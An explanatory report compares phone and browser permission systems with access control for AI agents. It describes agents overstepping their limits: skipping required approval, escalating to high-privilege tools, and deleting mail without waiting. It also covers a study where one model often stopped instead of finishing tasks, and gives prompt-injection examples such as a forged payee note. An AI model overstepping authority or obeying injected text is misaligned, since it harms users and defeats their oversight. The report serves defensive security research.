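# Smartphone and browser-extension permissions as a precedent for AI agent access

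## What permission systems control on phones, in browsers and in agents

A permission is a rule that lets a program use a given kind of data or device, or take a given kind of action. Software outside the program, usually the operating system or browser, enforces the rule, so the program cannot override it. Most people know permissions from their phones. They install apps from developers they know nothing about, and those apps could expose the contacts, photos and location records on the same device. Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, also put private data at risk because many can read the pages the user has open.

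An AI agent is software built around a language model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the model can call, for example to search a mailbox, write a file or run a command. If a user tells an agent to find the plumber's invoice in the user's mail and pay it, the agent has to search the mailbox, open an attachment and move money. As with phone apps and browser extensions, somebody has to decide how much access the agent gets for the task, how long the access lasts, and when the agent should check with the user.

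The usual standard for granting access is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task needs. A program that holds more is over-privileged. This matters even when the developer is honest, because an exploitable flaw does more damage in a program with privileges it never needed, as Au, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models*.

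### The sandbox, the permission and the manifest

Phones deny apps almost all access by default. Android, Google's phone operating system, isolates each app in a sandbox by giving it its own user ID and process, much as a shared Unix computer separates people's accounts. According to Google's *Application Sandbox*, the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission. An ordinary phone app for paying invoices would therefore fail at the first step of the errand, because it cannot open the mail app's stored messages. The kernel sits beneath all app code, so the sandbox works the same way whatever language an app is written in, and an app generally has to break the kernel's own security to get out. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a similar design for iPhones, in which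 each app has its own home directory and reaches other information only through services the system provides.

A permission lets an app do something its sandbox would otherwise block. Google's *Permissions on Android* divides what permissions protect into restricted data, such as the user's contacts, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. The developer lists the permissions an app may need in its manifest, a file included with the app. Apple's nearest counterpart is the entitlement, an entry that the developer includes when signing the app and that nobody can change afterwards.

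Android sorts permissions by risk. It grants "normal" permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, without asking the user. It reserves "signature" permissions for apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defined them. Permissions that reach private data or have larger effects on the device are "dangerous" and need the user's consent. Users grant a few very powerful abilities, such as drawing over other apps, through switches in the system settings.

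Consent to dangerous permissions has taken two main forms. An install-time permission is access that the phone or store lists when the user installs the software. The user must accept the whole list or do without the software. A runtime prompt is a dialog that appears while the software is in use and lets the user allow or deny one kind of access.

### The path of one request

Take a payment app that offers to fill in the payee from the user's contacts. On a current Android phone, following Google's *Request runtime permissions*, the request runs like this:

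1. The developer lists the contacts permission in the manifest before publishing the app.
2. The user taps the button for choosing a payee, and the app checks whether it already holds the permission. Google tells developers to repeat the check before every use, because an earlier grant may no longer stand.
3. If the app lacks the permission, it can first show a screen of its own that explains why it wants the contacts. It then calls on Android to display the runtime prompt. The app cannot alter that dialog, which names the kind of access but gives no reason for it.
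4. The user allows or denies the request, and Android passes the answer to the app.
5. After a grant, the app reads the contacts. After a denial, it should let the user carry on without the feature, here by typing in the plumber's name.

An app gains nothing by ignoring a refusal, because the system holds the data. According to Apple's *iOS 6.0*, an iPhone app that requests contacts before the user has answered receives a valid but empty list, and after a denial it receives no data. Apple also lets developers supply a sentence about the purpose of the request, which the system displays in its own prompt, according to Apple's *Protected resources*.

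According to Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6*, the phone prompts the user the first time an app requests contacts and applies the same answer to later requests, unless the user changes it in the settings. This is called ask on first use. A user who lets a payment app look up a plumber also lets it read every other contact in the address book and continue to do so later.

### How phone permissions changed after 2008

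Early phone permission systems had little in common. Au and colleagues compared six of them in 2011 and counted 75 permissions available to outside developers on Android, 24 on BlackBerry, 15 on Windows Phone 7, one each on iOS and HP's webOS, and none on Nokia's Maemo. They rated each system on how much control it gave users, how much information it conveyed and how much interaction it required. BlackBerry scored high on all three. It prompted users whenever an app tried something outside its default permissions, and they could allow the action once, allow it permanently or deny it permanently. In practice, many apps malfunctioned after a single denial, so users had something close to an all-or-nothing choice. Android required little interaction because users made one decision per app, at installation.

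iOS and Android later became more alike. In June 2012, MacRumors' *Apple Requires User Permission Before Apps Can Access Personal Data* reported that the coming iOS 6 would extend Apple's location prompt to other personal data. Android 6.0 then removed dangerous permissions from the installation step, according to Google's *Runtime permissions*. Later Android versions limited how long a grant lasts and which apps can get one, and Android 11 also restricted repeated requests.

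| Release | System | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Android 1.0 | Users accept an app's listed permissions as a whole when they install it | Au and colleagues |
| September 2012 | iOS 6 | Prompts cover contacts, calendars, reminders and photos as well as location | Apple |
| October 2015 | Android 6.0 | Runtime prompts replace install-time consent for dangerous permissions | Google |
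| September 2019 | Android 10 | Prompts offer "allow while in use"; text-message and call-log access needs an allowlist entry | Google |
| September 2020 | Android 11 | One-time grants for location, microphone and camera; resets for unused apps; no further prompt after two denials | Google |

### The same parts in a browser extension

An extension for Google's Chrome browser also has a manifest. The rules in Google's *Declare permissions* require the developer to list in it the browser functions the extension uses and, separately, its host permissions. Host permissions let an extension read or change pages on named websites, or on all of them. The browser plays the role that the operating system plays on a phone. It uses the manifest entries to determine which capabilities to expose to the extension, according to *Extension Permissions*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind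 Chrome.

An extension that pays the plumber would need host permissions for two sites, the user's webmail and the bank. It could then insert its own script into each site's pages. With the matching function permissions, it could also monitor network requests and read cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Phones control access to contacts, calendars and location separately, whereas host permissions control access by website. An extension with access to the webmail site can read every message the page displays, including the doctor's letter as well as the invoice.

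Chrome warns the user about many such permissions at installation and warns again when the developer changes the list of sites. Developers can also mark a permission as optional, and the user then grants it while using the extension.

### The same parts in an agent

Agents often reach mail and money through connectors, which are links that give an agent tools for an outside service. Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. To access the user's account, they commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. An OAuth scope is a named part of that access. For example, one scope might cover reading mail and another sending it.

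In the example of the plumber's invoice, the user has connected the mailbox and granted a scope for reading it. The model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and it selects the mail search. The agent's runtime, the conventional program around the model, runs the search and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The model then finds the amount and the account number and calls the payment tool.

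If the user never granted a scope for payments, the payment service can refuse the call. In an example from WorkOS, a company that sells login software, a file service refuses a call with an error message that names the missing scope, "files:write". The agent's software then combines that scope with the others and starts a new authorization. This stepwise consent is recent, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list for November of that year lists it among the major changes. Under the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, services should name the scopes they require so that agents do not request excessive ones.

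A scope works roughly like a phone permission. The service, rather than the agent, checks it, and it covers a whole kind of action for as long as the grant lasts. A payment scope with no further limits would let the assistant pay anyone. Many agent products therefore add an approval prompt, where the user decides whether to allow a single action before the agent takes it. The prompt can show the plumber's name, the amount and the account. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises Android developers to require this confirmation before a language model deletes data, sends messages or makes purchases.

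The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe an interface, and products handle approval differently. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. OpenAI's ChatGPT, in its ordinary chat mode, required approval for every action that fell under a permission policy. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser. OpenAI's Codex had an optional automatic reviewer, a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user.

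Some rules in agent products differ from phone permissions because they depend on the model to follow them. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine, including the popular OpenClaw. They write that in many such agents, the model, tools and file access share one trust domain, and some security policies exist only as written instructions to the model. Text that enters the context later can override those instructions. For example, an instruction not to read medical mail works only as long as the model complies. But if the user never connected the mailbox, the assistant cannot read it through the connector, whatever the model outputs.

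### How an agent differs from an app

Pirch and colleagues liken the whole agent product to an operating system, in which the runtime is the kernel, the tools are system calls, and the model is the untrusted user. A comparison with phone permissions instead treats the agent like an app, as outside software that requests access to a person's things. This comparison fits well for how access is requested and refused, but less well for what the app or agent does once it has access.

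**Choice of actions.** Each version of an app has fixed code, so a researcher can compare the permissions in its manifest with the functions it calls. An agent selects its tools as it works. Even a "skill", a written recipe for some task that users can add to an agent, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text, as Pirch and colleagues observe. The permissions the assistant needs therefore change with each request. It needs to read mail and make one payment for the invoice, but it needs neither permission if the next request is to tidy the calendar. Phone researchers could measure excess access for each app, but for agents it has to be measured for each task. Install-time permission lists also look like a poor model for agents. They already led phone users to grant access that an app might never use, and a list covering every future task would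 be longer still.

A mail app displays messages, but an agent reads them in the same context as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent mistakes text in a page, file or message for an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's bill, and the mailbox contains a forged note saying that the plumber has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent may pay a thief even if it has only the access the task requires.

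A milder form of this on phones is the "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its access. When phone users grant a permission, though, they are mostly deciding whether to trust an app and its developer. That decision protects them less with an agent, because anyone who can send the user an email could steer the assistant. Evidence on how well people recognize untrustworthy apps therefore applies to only part of the risk. The engineering of phone permissions is more applicable. Pirch and colleagues want an agent's restrictions to hold even after someone has manipulated the model, just as a kernel's restrictions hold after a user has fallen for a phishing message. Least privilege is also still useful, because it limits what a hijacked assistant can do.

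**Movement of data.** Phone permissions deal with one resource at a time, although apps can combine resources too. MacRumors noted in 2012 that LinkedIn had drawn criticism for sending users' iOS calendar entries to its own servers. Au and colleagues cite a complaint from earlier research that Android could not convey how much more dangerous certain permissions become in combination. Moving data between services is a side effect in an app, but it is the purpose of an AI assistant, which reads a figure in one service in order to act on it in another. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, tools called one after another share the same context, so if one tool reads a mailbox, the next can see its contents. Permission to read mail and permission to fetch web pages each look modest, but an assistant with both can send private mail to a stranger's website. A permission list copied from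 phones would show what the assistant can reach but not where the contents may go. Phones offer less guidance on rules for where data may go, but some of the research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey attach security labels to data and use them to restrict which tools may receive it.

A user who types "pay it" has already authorized some payment, so a prompt asking whether the assistant may make payments at all would add little. A tap on a phone screen also conveys some of the user's intent. Google advises developers to wait to request microphone access until the user presses the button for sending an audio message. But that button runs one function that the developer wrote, while "pay it" can leave open which of the plumber's two invoices to pay, whether to include a late fee, or whether to use an account number that differs from last year's.

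In current products, the model often fills those gaps. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without a prompt although the setting was "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. An agent could in principle need fewer prompts than an app because the request answers some of them in advance, so the rates at which phone users refuse prompts do not transfer directly to agents. The remaining prompts would concern the payee and the amount, which a dialog about access to contacts does not cover. Inference is also vulnerable to hostile text. If the model that infers what the user authorized has the forged note in its context, the note can distort that judgment as well as the payment.

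## Measuring excess access

Researchers measure excess access by listing the permissions a program holds and subtracting the ones it needs. On Android, an app's manifest lists the permissions it requests. Working out which ones it needs is harder, and Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to do this in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011).

### How Stowaway found unused permissions

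An app uses the phone's features by calling functions that Android provides, some of which check for a permission before they run. Google had not published a full list of these checks, so Felt and colleagues built one. They altered a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check and then called as many functions as they could. An automatic test generator got 60% of the functions to run without an error. A second generator, whose tests they could correct by hand, raised that to 85%, and to nearly 100% in the parts of Android where they had seen any permission checks. They then repeated tests with and without each permission to confirm the results. The finished list contained 1,259 functions that check for permissions. Google's documentation gave the requirements for only 78, and six of those entries disagreed with the tests.

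Stowaway then takes apart a compiled app and lists the protected methods it calls, the protected data stores it might query, and the protected system messages it sends or receives. The hardest cases involve reflection, a Java feature that lets an app call a method by a name it assembles while running. Stowaway traces how the app builds these names, but in 105 of 900 apps it could not resolve some of these calls.

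Finally, Stowaway looks up each operation in the map and removes the matching permissions from the list in the manifest. If an app's manifest lists internet, contacts and camera permissions, but the calls in its code need only the first two, the camera permission is left over and the app is over-privileged.

The study covered 940 apps. Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 that it checked automatically, or 35.8%, as over-privileged. The researchers reviewed the other 40 by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of those, and 17 were over-privileged. Three of its 42 warnings about individual permissions were wrong, an error rate of 7%. Felt and colleagues applied that rate to the 795 apps whose reflection Stowaway could handle and estimated that 30.4% of them were over-privileged. The true share could be higher, because Stowaway counts a permission as needed even if the code that uses it never runs.

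Most of these apps had only a few extra permissions. Among the over-privileged apps with fully handled reflection, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that developers were trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes, and the mistakes they traced support that reading. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% used the phone's own camera app, which holds the permission itself. Developers also confused permissions with similar names, left in permissions they had used only for testing, and copied bad advice. In May 2011, the third Google result for one Wi-Fi message wrongly stated that apps needed a permission to receive it. With little official documentation, developers had to guess or rely on message boards.

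Some excess may have been deliberate, though. Android did not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so developers had a reason to request access before they needed it.

### Why later counts differ

Bartel, Klein and colleagues, in *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework*, found much less excess: 129 of 1,421 apps, or 9%. They did the same subtraction and wrote it as a matrix calculation. Take a system with four methods and three permissions, in which methods 1 and 2 require permission p1, method 3 requires nothing and method 4 requires p2. An app that calls the first three methods has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying it by the table of requirements, with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, gives the permissions the app needs:

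(1, 1, 1, 0) × M = (1, 0, 0)

The app needs only p1. If its manifest lists p1 and p2, the excess is p2.

The 9% figure is uncertain because the paper gives two different counts of over-privileged apps from the official Android store. Its conclusion gives 35 out of 679, which matches the total of 129. Its results section gives 124 out of 679, which would raise the overall share to about 15%.

Even 15% is about half of Stowaway's figure. Bartel and colleagues left out apps that used reflection or loaded code while running, which removed 58% of their original sample. That probably explains little of the gap, since Stowaway flagged 31% of the apps that used no reflection. The choice of permissions probably explains more. Bartel and colleagues could not analyze eight permissions that Android checks outside its Java code, including those for the camera and for writing to external storage. Both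 were among the ten most common unnecessary permissions in Stowaway's results.

The map by Bartel and colleagues also assigned more permissions to some methods. They built it by tracing possible paths through Android's code, whereas Felt and colleagues ran the code and observed it. Tracing finds checks that happen only in rare conditions, such as in a method that requires access to the phone's state only when the number is the voicemail number. It can also find checks in code that never runs. The two maps agreed on 552 of the 671 methods that both teams covered, and Bartel and colleagues listed more permissions for the other 119. Counting more permissions as needed reduces the measured excess. Bartel and colleagues suggest combining the two techniques to get a lower and an upper bound.

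In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues tracked changes over time by running Stowaway on 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, each with at least three years of history. Of these apps, 25.2% were over-privileged throughout, 19.6% became over-privileged, and 11.6% went from over-privileged to holding only the permissions they used. These figures imply that the over-privileged share rose from about 37% to 45%. Apps added permissions 857 times and dropped them 183 times, and changes in Android itself accounted for fewer than 3% of these events. Among apps pre-installed by manufacturers, which users usually cannot remove, 66% were over-privileged.

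Part of the rise may come from the tool, because Felt and colleagues had mapped permissions for Android 2.2, while the app histories continued into 2012. One of the permissions that newly over-privileged apps most often added was for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payment. Android introduced that permission in version 2.3, so a tool using an outdated map could count it as unused even in an app that used it.

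### Unused access and unwanted use

All of these counts treat a permission as needed if the app's code uses it. Suppose a flashlight app reads the user's location and sends it to an advertiser. The code calls the location methods, so the subtraction finds no excess, although few people would think a flashlight app needs their location. Developers request permissions for advertising, analytics and personalization as well as for an app's main function. Code analysis can detect these uses but not whether the user wants them.

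Google tried a different test of need by comparing each app with its competitors. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) describes the system, which launched in August 2017. Store categories were too broad to identify competitors. "Travel and Local", for example, includes both navigation and hotel booking apps. Google therefore trained a language model on app titles, categories and descriptions, and on which apps store visitors clicked after viewing another app. The model placed each app in a 200-dimensional space, where apps with similar descriptions and audiences ended up close together. Gmail's nearest neighbor, another email app, was 0.41 away, while a messaging app was 0.68 away and a chess app 0.85. Nearly every app in the comparison had 190 to 200 peers.

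Google warned developers when their app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of similar apps requested. It raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018. The warning appeared in a report on the app's automated tests. It named the permission, gave the share of similar apps that used it, and added that "Users prefer apps that request fewer permissions". Developers could ignore the warning.

By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of those apps had dropped at least one permission. That figure overstates the effect of the warning. Google also tracked about 12,000 apps with equally unusual requests whose developers did not receive the test reports, and 45% of those dropped a permission too. Google did not assign developers to the two groups at random, so some of the 14-percentage-point difference may come from the kind of developer who uses Google's tests.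 Developers removed only 20% of the permissions they were warned about, but they removed another 45,866 that the warnings had not mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that a warning about one permission may have prompted developers to review the others.

These results suggest that what an app "needs" is less fixed than Stowaway's subtraction implies. Thousands of developers released new versions without permissions they had previously requested, so a permission in the manifest, or even a call in the code, did not mean that the app depended on it. Developers removed the permission to list the user's accounts in 65% of the cases where Google warned them about it, but removed the camera permission in only 7%. Some of those who kept a permission probably had good reason. In a later post, *Helping Developers with Permission Requests*, Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2020) note that an app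 may have a feature that none of its peers has, which is why Google left the decision to the developer.

Peer comparison also misses excess access when it is common among similar apps. If one flashlight app in ten collects location data, Google's system does not warn any of them.

### Subtraction for an agent

An agent's connectors and scopes show what access it has, much as a manifest does for an app. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) write in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP tools often have more authority than necessary. To check this, an auditor first has to find out what the tools can do. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) describe a program they built to do this for MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. It searches a server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such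 as running commands or writing files. It can also run the server in an isolated environment, send it hostile input and record what it does. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the search worked on the two written in Python but found nothing in the seven written in JavaScript. Running the servers exposed risky abilities in all nine.

An audit like this can show what access a server has, such as the ability to write files, but not whether that access is excessive, because that depends on what the user wants done.

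*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of an agent with access to more tools and more repositories than its task requires. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with an older type of access token that covers all of the user's repositories. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools and access to that repository, so the other tools and repositories are excess. Attackers can exploit this excess. In a case the paper cites, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents.

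The errand with the plumber's invoice works the same way. Suppose the user has connected a mailbox and a bank account, giving the agent the six kinds of access in the table, and has already saved the plumber as a payee.

| Access the assistant holds | Step that requires it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Find the invoice and open it | Needed |
| Send mail | None | Excess |
| Delete mail | None | Excess |
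| Pay saved payees | Pay the plumber | Needed |
| Add new payees | None | Excess |
| View past transactions | None | Excess |

Four of the six permissions are excess, and removing them would make the assistant safer. Without the right to add payees, for instance, it could not pay a new account in response to a forged note. The two remaining permissions are still broader than the errand requires. The assistant needs one message but can read the whole mailbox, and it needs to make one payment but can pay any saved payee any amount the bank allows. The subtraction does not detect excess within a single permission, and Stowaway had the same limitation.

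The result also holds for only one task, because an agent's needs change with each request. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack, but would be too narrow if the user next asked the agent to fix some code.

The list of calls is also harder to interpret for an agent, because an agent may have several ways to do the same job. If the assistant paid the plumber with a tool that controls the entire bank account, a log of its calls would make full control look necessary. Measuring an agent's excess access therefore also requires knowing whether a less powerful tool would have worked.

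### Which tool an agent picks

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task needs. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. One task is to record that an employee has a new manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system, which keeps a record and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database, which skips both steps. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its task alone, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

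The ordinary tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 used high-privilege tools much more often after errors. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

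One possible explanation is that agents fail to distinguish more powerful tools from less powerful ones. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running all 544 scenarios on eight models. One condition labeled each tool description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Another instructed the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before moving up. A third condition combined the two, and a control added irrelevant labels about response times. In their version of the scenarios, each ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second.

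The table gives two results for each model. "Early escalation" is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones. "Safe completion" is the share the agent finished without using any high-privilege tool.

| Model | Early escalation: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction | Safe completion: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
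| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
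| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels reduced early escalation in every model that had often escalated early, and irrelevant labels had no such effect. But labels alone hardly improved safe completion, except in Kimi K2.5. Most of the other models that had escalated early now tried each of the three ordinary tools once and used a powerful one after all three failed, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Combining the labels with an instruction to retry increased safe completion in seven of the eight models, compared with providing neither.

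A model can look very different on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios without help, but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated early, partly because it tended to stop and report the errors. Without help, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. A user might well prefer an agent that stops to one that bypasses the personnel system, but an agent that stops has not found the safe way to finish the task.

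These rates also depend on how often tools fail. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the tool errors, the two smaller Qwen models used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. They recommend labels as a low-effort addition to outside enforcement, not a replacement for it.

### Acting beyond what the user authorized

Like the flashlight app, an agent can use necessary access to do something the user did not want. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark for this, AuthorizationBench, in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the researchers collected 44 cases from sources such as news reports and online forums and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one case, an agent trying to fix a programming error has permission to consult a developer forum, but it posts a reply from the user's account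 that includes sensitive code.

The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol) in three agent programs, at low or high reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agents did something they weren't authorized to do. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The tasks recreate situations that make overstepping more likely, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

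The researchers found no correlation between how often a combination completed its tasks and how often it exceeded its authority, and more reasoning made no reliable difference. Prompt injection was not the main cause of overstepping. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions.

Narrower permissions can prevent some of these failures. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without waiting, apparently because her instruction had dropped out of the model's context as it worked through a large inbox. SmarterArticles reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Read-only access to the mailbox would have let the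 agent suggest deletions but not carry them out.

Permissions help less when the right action and the wrong one require the same access. If the assistant finds an older unpaid bill next to the plumber's invoice and pays both, it has used only the mail and payment access that the errand required. To prevent that, the user would have to set a payment limit in advance, or the assistant would have to ask before paying.

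## Choosing when to ask

An assistant that checks with the user before paying a plumber could ask at several points. Phones have used four approaches: asking when the user installs an app, asking the first time the app needs a kind of access, asking every time, and never asking. The timing affects how much users know when they answer and what they lose by refusing.

| When the system asks | What the user knows | What a refusal costs |
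|---|---|---|
| At installation | The app's description and reviews, and a list of everything it may access | The whole app |
| At first use | What they were doing when the prompt appeared, but not how the app will use the access later | The feature they were trying to use |
| At every use | The particular use, if the app is visible | That one action, though the user also has to answer every other prompt |
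| Never | Nothing at the time, and perhaps a record afterwards | The user cannot refuse, only undo the action or remove the app |

Android originally asked for permissions at installation, partly to spare users a stream of prompts. According to its documentation, people who see too many prompts start pressing "OK" on all of them. People pay less attention to a warning or prompt as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

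### Why install-time lists failed

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested in 2011 whether users noticed and understood Android's permission list. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They also interviewed 25 people in the San Francisco area and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. They did not mention security beforehand, so the participants had no special reason to look at permissions.

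Both studies found that about one user in six looked at the permission list. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 participants mentioned the list while it was on the screen or could describe it afterwards. Another ten knew about the list but didn't look at it, and the other ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. Habituation may explain this, since about 90% of apps displayed permission warnings. One participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it.

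Few people understood the permissions either. In the survey, only 8 of 302 people correctly answered all three of their questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. By that standard 21% of answers were correct, though 53% contained at least one correct option. In the laboratory, participants read out the permissions of an app they used, and the researchers then asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

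Some of the confusion came from the wording. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people who answered a question about this permission, 27 thought it let an app charge their credit card, and 30 knew it let an app place calls. Better headings could fix that, but they would not help users work out what an app cannot do. To know that an app can't send text messages, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions.

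When an app asks for permissions at installation, people have not yet used it and cannot connect a permission with the feature that needs it. Asking early did not prevent habituation either. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the installation screen much as they dismiss other dialogs.

The permission list helped a minority. Five of the 25 laboratory participants had noticed permissions before and could explain at least 70% of those they read. Five participants, not all from that group, described deciding not to install an app because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that a few expert users might protect everyone else by writing reviews. They advised against letting people grant permissions one by one until more users understood them, but Apple and Google both later allowed it.

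### What a first-use prompt leaves out

The runtime prompts in iOS and Android 6.0 give users more context and let them refuse one kind of access without giving up the app. Someone who has just tapped the button for choosing a payee can see why the app wants contacts. But the prompt also interrupts the payment, and refusing may mean more work. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), a study of Android users in China, included 18 interviews about this. It reports that people in the middle of a task felt pressure to grant access so that a feature would work. Experienced users granted more access, partly because they expected to be able to revoke it later.

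A first-use prompt also appears only the first time an app uses its access, though the app may use it many more times. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million app requests for things that permissions protect, or more than 100,000 per person per day.

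In 75.1% of these requests, nothing on the phone showed that the app was running. The screen was off for 60% of all requests. The app the person was using made 12% of them, and another 13% came from background services that gave some sign they were running, such as a music player.

Much of this activity was harmless. The most common invisible request was a check for a network connection, made about once every three seconds. But apps also obtained location data, or Wi-Fi data that can reveal location, 4,639 times per person on an average day, including 3,881 times when the app was invisible.

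The phones also took occasional screenshots when apps used any of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants the screenshots, told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 wanted to block at least one request. Participants wanted to block 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%. In about half of those cases, the participant thought the app didn't need the access. For example, one person could not see why an alarm clock needed their location. In about a third, the data seemed too private.

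These answers probably overstate how often people would refuse in practice, because blocking a request in an interview had no consequences. People accepted 84% of real Android permission prompts in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017).

The comparison between visible and invisible apps is more informative, because participants answered the same hypothetical question about both. They wanted to block 29% of requests from apps they were using and 43% of requests from apps in the background. Under ask-on-first-use, someone who lets a weather app read their location while they check the forecast also lets it read their location at night with the screen off. The developer can also time the app's first request for a moment when it looks reasonable.

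Asking every time would avoid this problem, but apps make too many requests. Wijesekera and colleagues counted how often apps read location, text messages or browser history, or sent a text. Excluding permission checks that exposed no sensitive data, they found about 5,100 cases per person per day, which would mean a prompt every 17 seconds around the clock.

Android's later options fall between these two approaches. "Only while using the app" blocks access in the background, where participants objected most. The study supports this distinction, because when the screen was on, a model based on the app's identity and visibility predicted people's choices better than one that also included the type of data. The option does nothing about the 29% of requests that people wanted to block from apps they were using.

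"Only this time" grants permission just for the occasion the user can see, so the app must ask again later. That suits an app that needs the camera once to photograph an invoice, but it would be tiresome for a map app that needs the user's location regularly. Android 11 did not offer this option for contacts, though a payment app may need them only once. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed reducing prompts by having software predict which requests a user would find unexpected and ask only about those.

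### Developers who delayed the change

Google gave developers about three years to adopt the runtime prompts introduced in Android 6.0, because Android ran on so many different devices. In the meantime, an app built for an older version could still get all its permissions at installation, even on a phone running Android 6.0, but its developer had to give up the new version's other features.

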